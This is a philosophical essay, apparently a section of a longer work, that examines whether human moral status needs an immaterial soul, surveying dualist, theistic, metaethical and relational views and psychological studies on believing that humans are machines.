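Hylomorphists and many substance dualists answer that all human beings share a nature, which no one can have more or less of. Someone under anaesthetic can't do arithmetic until she wakes, and a newborn can't until she is older. A man with severe brain damage may never be able to, but defenders of this view say he is still a rational kind of being, whose injury stops him from doing what such beings do. On their view, this is why his condition is a misfortune, while a rabbit's inability to add is not. This explanation of human worth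 covers everyone, whatever their abilities.

A materialist can accept most of the hylomorphist's view, because a shared nature needn't be immaterial. Biologists classify a brain-damaged man as human by his ancestry and the way his body develops, and a materialist who bases moral status on kind membership can do the same. Both she and the hylomorphist must then say that McMahan's impaired Superchimp has full moral status although an ordinary chimpanzee with the same mind doesn't, and this is no easier to believe if the Superchimp's nature is immaterial.

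A materialist who prefers to base human equality on abilities can borrow an idea from Rawls. All points inside a circle are equally inside it, even though some are nearer the centre. Likewise, people might be equals because each has at least the minimum capacity for a sense of justice, however much they have beyond that. Arneson's question about why differences above the minimum don't count still needs an answer. The political philosopher Ian Carter suggests that respecting people involves refusing to measure their abilities. Polling clerks treat voters this way when they hand a ballot paper to everyone on the list without asking who understands the economy. This is a reasonable account of how to treat competent adults, but it works less well for infants and for people who will never have the minimum capacity.

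Belief in rational souls doesn't guarantee equality. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature because they couldn't deliberate for themselves, and Aquinas thought that some people understand better than others because their bodies are better suited to it. Kraynak writes that reason "permits natural and social hierarchies", although he thinks that every human being has dignity. To get equality, a dualist has to add and defend the claim that worth depends on having a soul and not on how well it works. A materialist could equally claim that worth depends on being able to feel and not on how intensely one feels, but would have to defend that too.

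It is also unclear how anyone could tell who has a soul. John Locke raised this problem in the seventeenth century by discussing "changelings", a name then used for children who looked human but never learned to reason. His contemporaries were sure that such a child had a rational soul, but were ready to deny one to a child whose body was badly deformed. Locke asked how long a nose or how flat a face would make the difference. A modern dualist will reply that every living human being has a soul, whatever they look like. But if her only evidence that someone has a soul is that they are human, a materialist who bases moral status on being human will protect exactly the same people.

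The philosopher Edward Harcourt thinks people can recognise the special importance of human beings without appealing to a soul or a list of abilities. His *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas* draws on Cora Diamond's essay "Eating Meat and Eating People". If cannibalism were wrong only because it is wrong to kill people for food, there would be no objection to eating people who had already died. But people don't regard one another as food at all. They give one another names that connect them with families and ancestors, and treat corpses with solemnity. Like Diamond, Harcourt calls such habits "modes of response". He describes human dementia as "a tragedy, not a technical failure", and contrasts the powerful presence of a dead human being with a broken robot, which is rubbish.

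These responses extend to infants and people with dementia, and Harcourt believes they are part of our biology and come before any theory. But they don't always extend to everyone. Slave owners gave people new names and sold them by weight and age, and the fact that they responded to those people differently would not excuse them. The special treatment of corpses also shows that a response can be deep and proper without its object having moral status, since many people who would never eat a corpse don't think it can be wronged. Harcourt's account describes what it is like to recognise another human being, but it is less help to someone who has to persuade a slave owner.

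### Bulbs, sockets and vapours

In May 1643, Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how a soul could move a body. She thought that things moved when something pushed them, which requires contact, and that a soul that takes up no space couldn't touch anything. Descartes replied that people who think heaviness pulls a stone downwards don't imagine one surface pressing on another, and that the soul might move the body in a similar way. She answered that she would find it easier to believe the soul was material.

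Modern dualists have a better reply than Descartes did, because physics no longer requires causes to push. An electron repels another without touching it. But Kim found a problem that survives this reply. Suppose that two people decide at the same moment to raise their right hands. Each soul has made the same decision, so something must explain why the first soul moves the first hand rather than the second. If two gunmen fire at once, we can work out who hit whom from where they stood and where they aimed. Souls with no location have no such relations to hands. A dualist can say that each soul simply has a power over one particular body, and perhaps some facts about causes have no further explanation. That is consistent, though it makes the link between a person and her body rather mysterious. (She also has to deny causal closure, or else give up the idea that decisions move hands.)

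Hylomorphists regard the soul as the body's form, the way in which the body is alive, so they don't think it pushes the body. They have to explain instead how this form can go on existing once the body has gone, since a statue's shape doesn't survive melting.

Elisabeth also noticed that minds depend on bodies more than Descartes's theory suggests. She found it hard to see how a soul that could exist on its own, and had learned to reason well, could lose this ability because of "some vapours" in the body. There is now much more evidence of this dependence. A small stroke can leave a patient unable to understand speech, and Alzheimer's disease gradually destroys memories of a whole marriage. General anaesthetics seem to remove consciousness altogether.

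Swinburne compares the soul to a light bulb and the brain to its socket. The bulb won't shine if the socket is broken, but the light isn't part of the socket. The comparison explains why brain damage could stop a soul from working, but it explains less well why the effects are so selective. A faulty socket dims the whole light, whereas a brain injury can remove someone's ability to recognise faces and leave most else unchanged, or make a gentle man aggressive. Aquinas's account explains this better. He thought that the intellect needs images from the senses and memory, which, unlike the intellect, have bodily organs, and he pointed out that frenzy and lethargy stop people from thinking about things they already know.

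None of this proves that there are no souls, but the more a person's mental life depends on her brain, the less her soul can do by itself. Without a working brain, a soul would apparently have no thoughts, feelings or affections. It would be strange for a person's worth to lie entirely in something that might be inactive whenever she was under anaesthetic, unless it mattered because of what it could do when she woke.

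### Two women, one soul

Suppose that Clara and Dora are each sitting beside a dying husband, and that they feel the same grief, think the same kinds of thoughts and love their husbands equally. Clara has an immaterial soul, but Dora has none, and her grief, thoughts and love are processes in her brain. If a nurse mocked each of them, it is hard to see why only Clara would have a complaint. Or suppose that a father learned from a soul-detecting device that his daughter, unlike other children, had no soul. He might worry about what would happen to her after she died, but he would have no reason to stop giving her medicine when her ear hurt.

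Many dualists will say that Dora is impossible, because nothing without a soul could feel or love. They may be right, but then they value the soul as a means to feeling and love, much as people value oxygen as a means to staying alive. If this is the soul's only contribution, a materialist and a dualist agree that Clara matters because she can feel and love, but disagree about whether this requires a soul.

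A soul by itself doesn't seem to be enough to give something the moral worth of a person. If God attached a soul to a pebble, but it would never think, feel or want anything, a child who threw the pebble into the sea wouldn't seem to have done anything terrible.

A dualist could say instead that Clara's soul gives her a longer future. If she is immortal, more is at stake in how her life goes, and someone who corrupted her might harm her for ever. But immortality doesn't clearly give her a stronger claim not to be killed. Death would end Dora's existence but not Clara's, so a murderer might take more from Dora. Even if Clara has more to gain or lose overall, it doesn't follow that Dora has no claims.

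The test is less decisive for people who have lost nearly everything that Clara and Dora have in common. Suppose that two patients will never be conscious again, and only one of them still has a soul. The soul could make a difference here, because a materialist cannot point to any grief or love in either patient. Someone who is sure that both patients keep their full moral status can reasonably look for its source outside their mental lives. That source could be a soul, but it could also be their membership of the human species, the wishes they once had, or God.

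### Made in the image of God

Kraynak asks why a rational soul should confer special status on anyone, and answers that it would do so only if the universe had a rational order in which intelligent beings held the top place for some necessary reason. He finds support in the physicist Paul Davies, who thinks that matter's tendency to organise itself made the emergence of minds in some sense inevitable, and expects life and consciousness to be widespread in the universe. But even if Davies is right, the inevitability of minds wouldn't give them worth, since hydrogen was at least as likely to appear and nobody owes it respect.

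Kraynak calls these premises speculative and finally turns to the Bible. He notes that Genesis gives human beings the image of God without saying which of their features constitutes it. Augustine thought it was reason. Kraynak thinks the omission is deliberate, and that human dignity comes from God's "mysterious election", his choice to love human beings above other creatures. On this view, a newborn and a philosopher have the same dignity because God's love doesn't depend on what either can do. Less reassuringly, Kraynak also thinks the Bible implies that people can partly lose the divine image, for example by committing murder.

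In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on artificial intelligence, Leo XIV (2026) similarly starts from what God has made people to be, not from what they can do. The encyclical opens with the words "Humanity, created by God in all its grandeur". Its chapter on the foundations of Catholic social teaching begins with the sections "The human person: image of the Triune God" and "The equal dignity of all human beings". Discussing the encyclical, Commonweal (2026) likewise concludes that the fundamental value of a life "has nothing to do with your intelligence, say, or your productivity".

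According to the National Catholic Register's *No, AI Isn’t Conscious. But Saying So Invites Further Discernment*, Leo also denied that AI systems are conscious but didn't say why. The article points out that he could have cited the Catholic doctrine that God directly creates each human soul. That doctrine would explain why biology isn't enough to produce a human mind, but it wouldn't rule out God giving souls to other things, the possibility Schwitzgebel and Garza raised about machines.

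The American philosopher Meghan Sullivan separates the question of dignity from the question of consciousness. In a lecture described in Patheos' *AI and Human Dignity*, she said that in the Christian view every human being has inherent worth because God created each one in his image. *How to be human in an age of AI* (In Trust) describes a framework from her team at Notre Dame that lists dignity separately from embodiment, love, transcendence and agency. In *Dignity vs. consciousness*, Sullivan (2026) also argues that human minds do more than process information because they "grasp truth, goodness and beauty", which she considers objective features of reality.

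If grasping truth gave people dignity, newborns would again be a problem, since they grasp very little truth. Sullivan can avoid this by treating the divine image as the source of dignity and the grasp of truth as one way the image shows itself. Because she separates dignity from consciousness, she can then say that a permanently unconscious patient keeps his dignity, which is a clear advantage. The separation also means that a conscious machine might have no dignity. But torturing the machine would still be wrong if it could suffer, so consciousness has to matter morally even if dignity comes from something else.

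The Catholic Herald's *The machine in the garden* (2026) asks whether intelligence could confer the kind of dignity that Christianity regards as intrinsic to the human person. But dignity that comes from God may not be intrinsic. America Magazine's *A.I., the Incarnation and the true source of human dignity* (2026) locates its source in God's action, which gives people "an origin and a destination that no machine or model shares". An origin is a fact about history, and a perfect duplicate of a person, like a perfect forgery of a banknote, needn't share it. If God loved Clara but not her perfect duplicate, the two would differ in status despite having the same intrinsic properties.

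Theists can reply that this is the wrong sense of "intrinsic". God loves people, but not because they are useful to him, so they matter for their own sake even if they matter because of their relation to him. This is a good reply, but a theist who gives it must reject premise 5 of the argument from materialism, which says that intrinsic moral status depends only on what a thing is in itself. Without that premise, the argument fails even if people are wholly physical.

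The Christian philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff accepts that human worth is relational. In *Justice: Rights and Wrongs* (2008), he argues that people in the last stages of dementia lack whichever capacity a philosopher proposes as the basis of that worth. He concludes that human rights rest on the worth that God bestows on all human beings by loving them. Critics will ask a version of Plato's question, whether God loves human beings because they are worth loving or they are worth loving because God loves them. If they are already worth loving, God's love isn't the source of their worth. If they aren't, God could apparently have given the same worth to a stone by loving it.

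One reply is that people have worth because they resemble God. The American philosopher Robert Adams held that finite things are good by resembling God. Such a resemblance would depend on what people are like, so Clara's duplicate would have it too. But people presumably resemble God by understanding, choosing and loving, and Dora does all of these without a soul. If God is good because he is loving, she resembles him in a respect that makes him good.

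A theist who grounds human worth in God's love does not need the soul either, because God could love a creature made entirely of matter. Van Inwagen and Baker, both Christians, believe that human beings are wholly material, and neither thinks that this makes people less precious to God.

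## Whether a purely physical world can contain moral status at all

A complete physical description of a hospital ward would give the position and charge of every particle in it. It wouldn't mention that anybody ought to help the patient in the third bed. If her claim on the nurses isn't among the physical facts, a materialist may seem to have no room for it. This worry doesn't depend on comparing her with a machine. It goes roughly like this:

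1. A complete physical description of the world mentions no values.
2. Everything that exists is physical or wholly fixed by the physical.
3. Physical facts can't fix moral facts.
4. So there are no moral facts, and nobody has moral status.

Line 1 is true but proves little alone, since the description wouldn't mention hospitals either, and hospitals exist. The argument depends on line 3.

### Mackie on the strangeness of values

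The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie began *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) by claiming that there are no objective values. One of his reasons was that such values would be too strange to fit into the world that science describes. The encyclopedia entry *The Argument from Queerness*, named after Mackie's term for this reasoning, distinguishes several strands in it.

- Motivation: an objective value would exist whatever anyone felt about it, yet knowing about it would be enough to make a person pursue it.
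- Reasons: it would give people reasons to act whatever they wanted. A bakery gives a reason to visit only to someone who wants bread, but the wrongness of torture is supposed to give a reason even to a torturer who enjoys his work.
- Dependence: an act may be wrong because it is cruel, but its cruelty doesn't logically entail its wrongness, so something must connect the two.
- Knowledge: people would need a special faculty for detecting values, unlike sight or any other ordinary way of finding things out.

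Mackie knew that quarks and black holes are strange too, but physicists need them to explain what they observe. He also allowed that things can be good as means to an end, or right according to the rules of an institution. Most readers classify him as an error theorist, someone who thinks that moral judgements are meant to describe the world but never do so correctly, much as an atheist thinks of statements about God's love. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* disputes this and argues that he denied objective values without being any kind of moral nihilist.

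The point about motivation is probably the weakest. Someone can sincerely believe that eating meat is wrong and still order a steak without reluctance, which suggests that moral facts needn't motivate everyone who knows them.

The point about reasons is harder to answer. A common reply, known as the "companions in guilt" argument, is that reasons for belief also seem to apply to people whatever they want. For example, a juror who believes that the killer was left-handed and that the defendant can use only his right hand has a reason to think him innocent, however much she wants to convict him. The philosopher Jonas Olson accepts the comparison and rejects both kinds of reason. He thinks the rules of reasoning apply only to people who are reasoning, as the rules of chess apply only to people who are playing chess. His view is consistent, but it implies that nobody has a reason of the kind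 he rejects to believe the argument from queerness.

Even if the juror's reasons are real, moral reasons might not be, because logic may require her beliefs to be consistent without requiring her to care about anybody.

### Rosenberg's nice nihilism

The American philosopher Alex Rosenberg argues in *The Atheist's Guide to Reality* that a world fixed entirely by physics seems to leave no place for moral facts. He denies that anything, including human life, is good or bad in itself. He doesn't infer that everything is permitted, because that would also be a moral claim.

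His main argument concerns evolution:

1. Almost everyone, in every culture, accepts the same core morality. It includes rules such as not hurting a newborn for no reason and not punishing the innocent.
2. This core morality affected our ancestors' chances of surviving and reproducing, so natural selection shaped it.
3. If the core morality that natural selection favoured were also correct, this couldn't be a coincidence. Either selection favoured it because it was correct, or it is correct because selection favoured it.
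4. Selection can't have made it correct, since there is nothing morally right about having a lot of grandchildren.
5. Selection didn't favour it for being correct, since selection is bad at finding the truth. It has also encouraged false religious beliefs, xenophobia and the subordination of women.
6. So core morality isn't correct, and neither is any other morality.

To defend line 1, Rosenberg argues that most moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts. He thinks even the Nazis, apart from the psychopaths among them, largely shared our core morality and combined it with wildly false beliefs about their victims.

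Line 3 leaves out a possibility. Evolution presumably gave people a rough sense of number because it helped them to survive, and they later used their general intelligence to work out arithmetic. Selection didn't make arithmetic true, and it didn't favor people for knowing about prime numbers. Similarly, it may have given people a dislike of their own pain and an ability to reason, and they may have worked out that other people's pain is bad too. Rosenberg's remark that enlightened people can see through sexism suggests something like this, though he could say that they have only come to dislike it. He could also point out that mistakes in arithmetic can make bridges collapse, whereas moral mistakes have no such obvious test. His argument is a good reason to distrust unexamined moral feelings, but it doesn't show that there are no moral truths.

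Rosenberg thinks his conclusion will do little harm. Writing for the online magazine Rorotoko, he compares niceness to other complex traits, with most people near a fairly high average and a few saints and psychopaths at the extremes. So the nurse will probably help the patient in the third bed, because evolution has disposed her to be kind. But on his view nobody has moral status, so the patient has no claim to be helped, and a nurse who felt nothing and walked past would be making no moral mistake. Philosophers who debate which beings have moral status usually assume that some do. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) make this assumption explicitly in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* when they discuss whether moral status requires consciousness.

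### Why a soul doesn't help

Neither Mackie's argument nor Rosenberg's argument about evolution has a premise about what persons are made of. If the patient had an immaterial soul, a complete description of the ward would have to include what her soul thinks and feels and how it acts on her brain. It still wouldn't include the claim that anyone ought to help her. David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morality pass from "is" to "ought" without explaining how, and concluding that she ought to be helped because she has a soul needs as much explanation as concluding it because she has a brain.

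Mackie's puzzle about reasons would also arise in a world of pure spirits. If it is strange that activity in a stranger's nerves should give everyone a reason to act, it is just as strange that a disturbance in an immaterial substance should do so.

A dualist might answer that souls have value and that this needs no explanation. But a materialist could say the same about creatures that feel, and the dualist would then have to explain why their value is more mysterious than the value of souls.

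Many dualists appeal to God instead, and Mackie thought that theism might make sense of objective values. But a Christian materialist such as van Inwagen can also appeal to God. Rosenberg doubts that this appeal succeeds, because he thinks God must have chosen the right moral rules because they were already right. He calls the problem of justifying morality "a serious one for everybody".

### Moral facts as natural facts

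Moral naturalists think that science could in principle describe moral facts. They can agree with Mackie that nothing has the strange properties he rejected, and still deny that moral status requires them. They think we can revise our account of what wrongness is and still believe in it, as physicists did with light. Error theorists think wrongness doesn't exist, as doctors came to think about the demons once blamed for disease.

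The "Cornell realists", including David Brink, compare goodness to water. Nobody could have discovered that water is H₂O by thinking about the word "water", and similarly the natural property that goodness consists in may not be obvious from the meaning of "good". They also think moral facts help explain events. For example, the injustice of slavery may help explain why people rebelled against it. If so, people can learn about injustice from its effects, without a special moral faculty.

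The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson argues from supervenience instead. In outline:

1. Two situations that are alike in every non-moral respect must also be alike morally.
2. So for every possible situation that contains a wrong act, there is a complete non-moral description, and any situation that fits it contains a wrong act too.
3. Join all these descriptions together with "or". The result is an endless description that fits wrong acts, and only wrong acts, in every possible situation.
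4. If two expressions fit exactly the same things in every possible situation, they stand for the same property.
5. So wrongness is a property that one could in principle describe without moral words.

Line 4 is disputable. "Triangle with equal sides" and "triangle with equal angles" fit exactly the same figures, yet having equal sides seems different from having equal angles. Jackson would say that this is one property with two descriptions. An error theorist could also accept line 1 and say that no possible act is wrong, which would leave nothing to join in line 3. Jackson's argument therefore concerns what kind of property wrongness is if some acts are wrong, and doesn't establish that any are.

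The main complaint against naturalism is that it leaves out the "ought". Suppose wrongness turned out to be the property of causing needless suffering. A torturer could agree that he causes needless suffering and ask why he should stop. A naturalist can reply that the suffering is the reason to stop, and that no fact of any kind could force the torturer to care. Critics such as Parfit would say that a fact could give him a reason to stop even if he didn't care, and that naturalists haven't explained how.

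### Truths that are neither physical nor supernatural

Parfit gave his own answer in *On What Matters* (2011). He imagined someone in a burning hotel who can survive only by jumping into a canal. It is a natural fact that jumping would save the person's life, but Parfit thought that the person *ought* to jump was a different sort of fact, about what counts in favour of what. He held that there are irreducible truths of this kind and that, like mathematical truths, they don't depend on strange objects existing somewhere.

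A materialist about persons can accept Parfit's view that, in every possible world, agony gives people a reason to relieve it. If the view is right, this truth about reasons adds nothing to the makeup of a patient in agony, so everything about her can still be physical. And because the truth never varies, two patients who were physically alike, in physically identical circumstances, could not have different claims on their nurses.

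Parfit's view is weakest in explaining how people could know moral truths. On his view these truths have no effects, so nobody can detect them, and it is unclear why people's beliefs about them should be accurate. Parfit answered that mathematical truths have no effects either and that people know them by thinking. But science relies on mathematics, which is a reason to believe mathematical truths, and it doesn't seem to rely on truths about what people ought to do.

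### Value from the standpoint of agents

Constructivists think that moral truths depend on the standpoint of beings who choose and act. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard developed the version closest to Kant. In *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, she holds that ends become good when people choose them rationally. She contrasts this "rationalist" account with subjectivism, which identifies good ends with what people enjoy or desire, and with Moore's view that goodness is a property ends have in themselves.

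Her argument for human worth starts from this idea. When Maya decides to learn the cello, she treats playing it as worthwhile. If her choice is what makes it worthwhile, she must credit herself with the power to give things value. She must then regard herself, and everyone else who has this power, as valuable. If the argument works, the only fact it needs that physics leaves out is that there are people who make choices.

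In a detailed reply, *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, Langton (2007) doubts nearly every step of the argument. Maya could think she has the power to give things value without thinking anyone else has it. And the source of something good need not be good itself, since "chicken manure can produce good roses".

Korsgaard later said that human beings also give themselves their own value. Langton tests this against the case of Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian who studied Kant's philosophy and wrote to him in 1791 after a love affair ended. In a second letter she told him that nothing attracted her any more and that she almost found herself "superfluous, unnecessary". If people have value only because they value themselves, she was right. Langton thinks she was plainly wrong, and that Kant would have agreed, because he thought nobody could lose their dignity by ceasing to believe in it.

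Korsgaard could answer that anyone who acts on reasons is committed to valuing herself, even if she doesn't do so, just as a debtor still owes money she has forgotten about. Maria would then still have value. But Langton quotes Korsgaard as writing that value exists only if life is worth living, "and that depends on what we do", which sounds much closer to the bleak conclusion.

### Speaking without describing

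Expressivists think that moral judgements express attitudes and don't describe anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, A. J. Ayer compared "Stealing money is wrong" to saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. On this view, physics is not incomplete for leaving out moral facts, because moral judgements don't state facts.

However, moral sentences don't work much like cheers. Someone can say "If stealing is wrong, then helping a thief is wrong" without disapproving of stealing, and can use the sentence in an argument. Later expressivists, notably Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, have worked out elaborate accounts of how this is possible, but philosophers still disagree about whether those accounts succeed.

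Blackburn denied that expressivists must think cruelty would be fine if everybody came to approve of it. He could say that kicking dogs would be wrong even then, because he disapproved of it in all circumstances, including those in which people liked it. This is a good answer for someone who shares his attitudes. An expressivist can offer arguments and appeals to sympathy to someone who doesn't share them, but can't point to a fact independent of all attitudes that the person has overlooked.

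### Sellars and the community of persons

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars applied a similar idea to the word "person". In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, he contrasted the "manifest image", in which people think, choose and live among coloured objects, with the "scientific image", in which everything is a system of particles or whatever replaces them in a final physical theory. He gave priority to the scientific image and asked whether persons could fit into it.

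Sellars thought that thoughts were the easiest part of the mind to fit into a purely physical world. Someone who follows a chess match by telegraph knows that a bishop has moved without knowing what the bishop is made of, because a bishop is whatever plays the bishop's part in the game. If thoughts are likewise whatever plays a certain part, they could be brain processes. Sensations were harder to fit in because a patch of red seems to be red in every part, while a group of neurons eventually divides into single neurons, which aren't groups. Sellars hoped that a future physics without particles might solve this problem.

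Even if it did, he thought, nobody could translate "person" into purely scientific terms, since a person has rights and duties and no "ought" can be reduced to an "is". His solution was that calling something a person both describes it and counts it as a member, or possible member, of a community that includes oneself. The members of such a community share intentions about how they shall behave, for example that we shall not leave one another in pain. To think in this way, he wrote, is "to rehearse an intention". The language of persons therefore only has to be "joined" to science, not reconciled with it.

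Suppose a neuroscientist gives the nurse a full account of the patient's brain. If "She is one of us" were a theory about what was inside the patient, the account might refute it. If it expresses an intention to treat her in certain ways, the nurse can learn from the account how to carry out the intention, but the account can't show it to be false. The philosopher Willem deVries adds that the scientific image must itself include the language of individual and shared intentions, which complicates Sellars's claim that science has priority on questions of what exists.

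What science can't refute, it can't support either. A tribe that intends to leave strangers in pain makes no scientific error, and Sellars doesn't explain in this essay what other error it makes. He does say that the widest community consists of everyone with whom one can have a meaningful conversation, so dolphins and Martians might belong to it. A newborn could count as a possible member. A dog never could, though, nor perhaps could a man with very severe brain damage, so Sellars needs some other account of why people can wrong them. (He admitted that a proper defence would take a whole book.)

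### Status from relationships

Some recent writers on machines also look for moral status in the relations between beings rather than in a property each has alone. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines a hospital power failure that forces someone to choose between saving a patient and saving an intelligent computer. He thinks the computer would be a person only if this choice could be a real moral dilemma. People would then have to be able to grieve seriously for the computer and feel remorse at having let it die. He argues that these responses make sense only towards something with a rich, expressive life among others.

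Sparrow begins with human feelings, as P. F. Strawson does in his account of responsibility. But Sparrow allows that people might feel the wrong things, so he doesn't think that a machine's moral status depends on how people actually respond to it.

David Gunkel, an American philosopher of technology, observes that every list of qualifications for moral status has left somebody out. He considers consciousness too obscure to be a qualification, since nobody can observe it in another being. He proposes starting instead with the relationship between those who act and those they affect. This approach is attractive because philosophers have failed to agree on a list.

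If moral status came from being included by others, a person could lose it when relationships ended. An old man might outlive his friends and family and move to a town where nobody speaks to him, and his status would fade as people forgot him. It would also be hard to say what was wrong with past exclusions. People who object to slavery usually mean that enslaved people already had a claim to freedom, which their owners ignored. If that claim depended on the owners' acceptance, enslaved people would have had no claim until their owners accepted them.

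Gunkel draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, and can reply with one of his ideas. For Levinas, another person's face makes a demand on us before we have decided what sort of being we are facing, so the demand isn't ours to withdraw. This is a better view, but it needs an explanation of why a face makes a demand and a doorknob doesn't. The natural explanation is that the face belongs to somebody, which brings back the sort of property Gunkel wanted to avoid.

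### In itself and for its own sake

In *Two distinctions in goodness* (2012, first published in 1983), Korsgaard separates two contrasts that philosophers often treat as one. The first is between intrinsic value, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic value, which it gets from another source. The second is between valuing a thing as an end and valuing it as a means. People can therefore value something as an end even if its value is extrinsic.

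Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2000), in *A distinction in value*, agree that things and persons can be valuable for their own sake because of their relations to other things. Langton is less sure about some of the usual examples, such as a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. She thinks people value the dress for the sake of its link with Diana, as a man might value his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage. So they value the dress neither as a means nor for its own sake.

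On every answer above except error theory, a person can matter as an end. These answers differ over whether her status is strictly intrinsic, meaning that a perfect duplicate of her must share it.

| Answer | Must a perfect duplicate have the same status? |
|---|---|
| Naturalism | Yes, if the natural property that gives status is intrinsic |
| Parfit's irreducible truths | Yes, if the fact that gives others a reason is intrinsic |
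| Korsgaard's later view | Yes, if the duplicate values itself as the original does |
| Expressivism | Yes, according to speakers who care only about what people are like in themselves |
| Sellars's community | No, since the community might include only one of them |
| Gunkel's relationships | No, since their relationships might differ |

The entry for Korsgaard is surprising because she presented conferred value as the alternative to intrinsic value. Langton points out that a woman who confers value on herself needs nobody else, so she could have this value even if she were alone in the universe. *Value Theory* (2014) describes the same test, which asks whether a universe containing only one thing would be good. The woman's value depends only on her relation to herself.

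Value can be intrinsic and still be subjective. On Korsgaard's later view, Maria von Herbert's value would have come entirely from within her and would have disappeared when she stopped believing in it. If God's love gave her value, that value would be extrinsic, but she couldn't have lost it by despairing. People who insist that human worth is intrinsic often seem to want a guarantee that nobody's opinion can take it away. Langton uses "unconditioned" for value that doesn't depend on anything else, including anybody's valuing it.

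A naturalist or a follower of Parfit can offer that guarantee without appealing to a soul. If the patient's agony is enough to give the nurses a reason to help her, she keeps her claim to their help even if they all despise her and she despises herself. Sellars and Gunkel find this guarantee harder to offer because they let status depend on relations. But that dependence also lets them reject premise 5 of the argument from materialism.

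## What believing that humans are machines does to people

Even if materialism is compatible with people having moral status, belief in it could make them treat one another worse if enough of them concluded that it means they have none. In the same way, a false rumour that a bank is failing can ruin the bank. Psychologists can study whether belief in materialism has this effect, but their findings wouldn't tell us whether materialism is true.

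### Dennett on the belief environment

Dennett took the danger seriously, although he thought science had "utterly discredited" the immaterial soul. *How to Protect Human Dignity from Science*, his main essay for the President's Council on Bioethics volume, describes a "belief environment", the attitudes and expectations that nearly everybody takes for granted and expects others to take for granted. In parts of rural America, for example, people leave their houses unlocked. The habit can survive a few thefts, but once the neighbours start locking up, going back is very hard. Dennett thought that a newspaper series on how many people lock their doors might be enough to end the habit.

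He described a similar fear about human life. If people concluded, rightly or wrongly, that life isn't sacred and that bodies are commodities, they might lose the security that trust and respect depend on.

Dennett responded by pointing to how people treat corpses, rather than by looking for a special ingredient inside each human being. People handle corpses with ceremony even though they know that a corpse feels nothing. Sending the dead to landfill in biodegradable bags wouldn't hurt them, but it would change how the living imagine their own deaths. He thought the same reasoning supports erring on the side of concern for patients in a persistent vegetative state, who may or may not be suffering.

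At a President's Council on Bioethics meeting in 2007, the political scientist Peter Lawler read Dennett as saying that dignity, like free will and love, is a useful illusion. Lawler was wrong about free will, since Dennett was a compatibilist. Dennett's essay also lists abilities he thought set humans apart morally, such as living by codes of conduct and planning projects that take centuries. But Lawler's reading fits what Dennett says about corpses and unconscious patients. If a doctor respects a patient only because of the effect on everybody else, he isn't treating her as someone who matters for her own sake.

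### Whether people start out as dualists

How much materialism would disturb people depends partly on what they already believe. In *Natural-Born Dualists*, the psychologist Paul Bloom (2004) argues that even babies think of bodies and souls as separate. When his son Max was six, Bloom asked him what the brain does. Max said that it was for seeing, hearing and solving problems, but that he himself loved his brother and pretended to be a kangaroo, perhaps with some help from his brain. Bloom also describes an experiment in which Jesse Bering and David Bjorklund told children a story about a mouse eaten by an alligator. The children tended to say that the mouse's brain no longer worked but that he still loved his mother.

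*Are You a Closet Dualist?* explains how Bloom thinks such beliefs arise. Children expect an object to move only when something touches it. But a hand reaches for a cup of coffee because somebody wants coffee, and one way to make sense of this is to suppose that minds aren't physical.

Bloom now seems to have exaggerated when he wrote, in an essay for Project Syndicate, that nobody outside a small minority of philosophers and scientists takes seriously the view that people are "machines made of meat". Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues did find, in *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs*, that people in six populations thought knowledge and desires more likely than bodily states to outlast death. *Does she still love and feel hungry?* reports the same contrast among 10,195 people in 24 countries. In most of those countries, however, the most common answer was that everything stops at death,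 which suggests that many people are materialists by default and learn dualism from their culture.

Bloom connects dualism with what Peter Singer calls the moral circle, the set of beings that matter to us. People become more willing to help someone when they take that person's perspective. If they see others only as bodies, they can come to find them disgusting, and Bloom says that every movement to stigmatise a group has exploited this disgust.

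Seeing someone only as a body, in this sense, means ignoring what he thinks and feels. The psychologist Nick Haslam describes a related attitude, mechanistic dehumanisation, in which people regard others as cold and unfeeling, like robots. A materialist who thinks that her neighbour's grief is a process in his brain hasn't dehumanised him in either way, because she agrees that he is grieving. The psychological question is whether people can hold her view without also adopting either of these attitudes.

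Bloom believes there are no souls. In *There are no souls* (2006), he replies to Lee and George's warning that materialism would undermine the norms against killing and eating people. He thinks this doesn't follow, and that learning we are closer to other animals than we thought should make us kinder to them. But he does expect "profound moral and legal consequences" if most people stop believing in souls, such as in how they think about abortion.

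### Cheating after reading Francis Crick

In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler published two experiments that seemed to show that a mechanistic view of people could easily corrupt those who held it. Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2020) describe both in detail in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*

In the first experiment, 30 participants read a passage by Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA. Some read a passage that dismissed free will, and the others read one about consciousness that didn't mention free will. They then did 20 sums on a computer for money. The experimenters told them that a fault would make each answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and that nobody would know whether they had pressed it. Those who had read the passage against free will let the answers appear more often. The groups differed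 by 0.88 standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

Participants in that experiment could cheat by doing nothing, so Vohs and Schooler made cheating more active in the second, which had 122 participants in five groups. Some read 15 statements supporting determinism, spending a minute on each. Participants then answered 15 test questions for a dollar per correct answer, and some groups could overpay themselves undetected. Those who had read the determinist statements and could cheat took home 0.84 standard deviations more money than the other groups.

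Other researchers had cited these experiments about 850 times by 2020, but the results have not held up well. The Open Science Collaboration, which tried to repeat 100 psychology studies, failed to reproduce the effect on cheating. Nadelhoffer and colleagues then ran five studies with between 162 and 982 participants each, and registered their plans for four in advance. They had trouble changing people's beliefs about free will, and describe their attempts to replicate the original findings as "largely unsuccessful".

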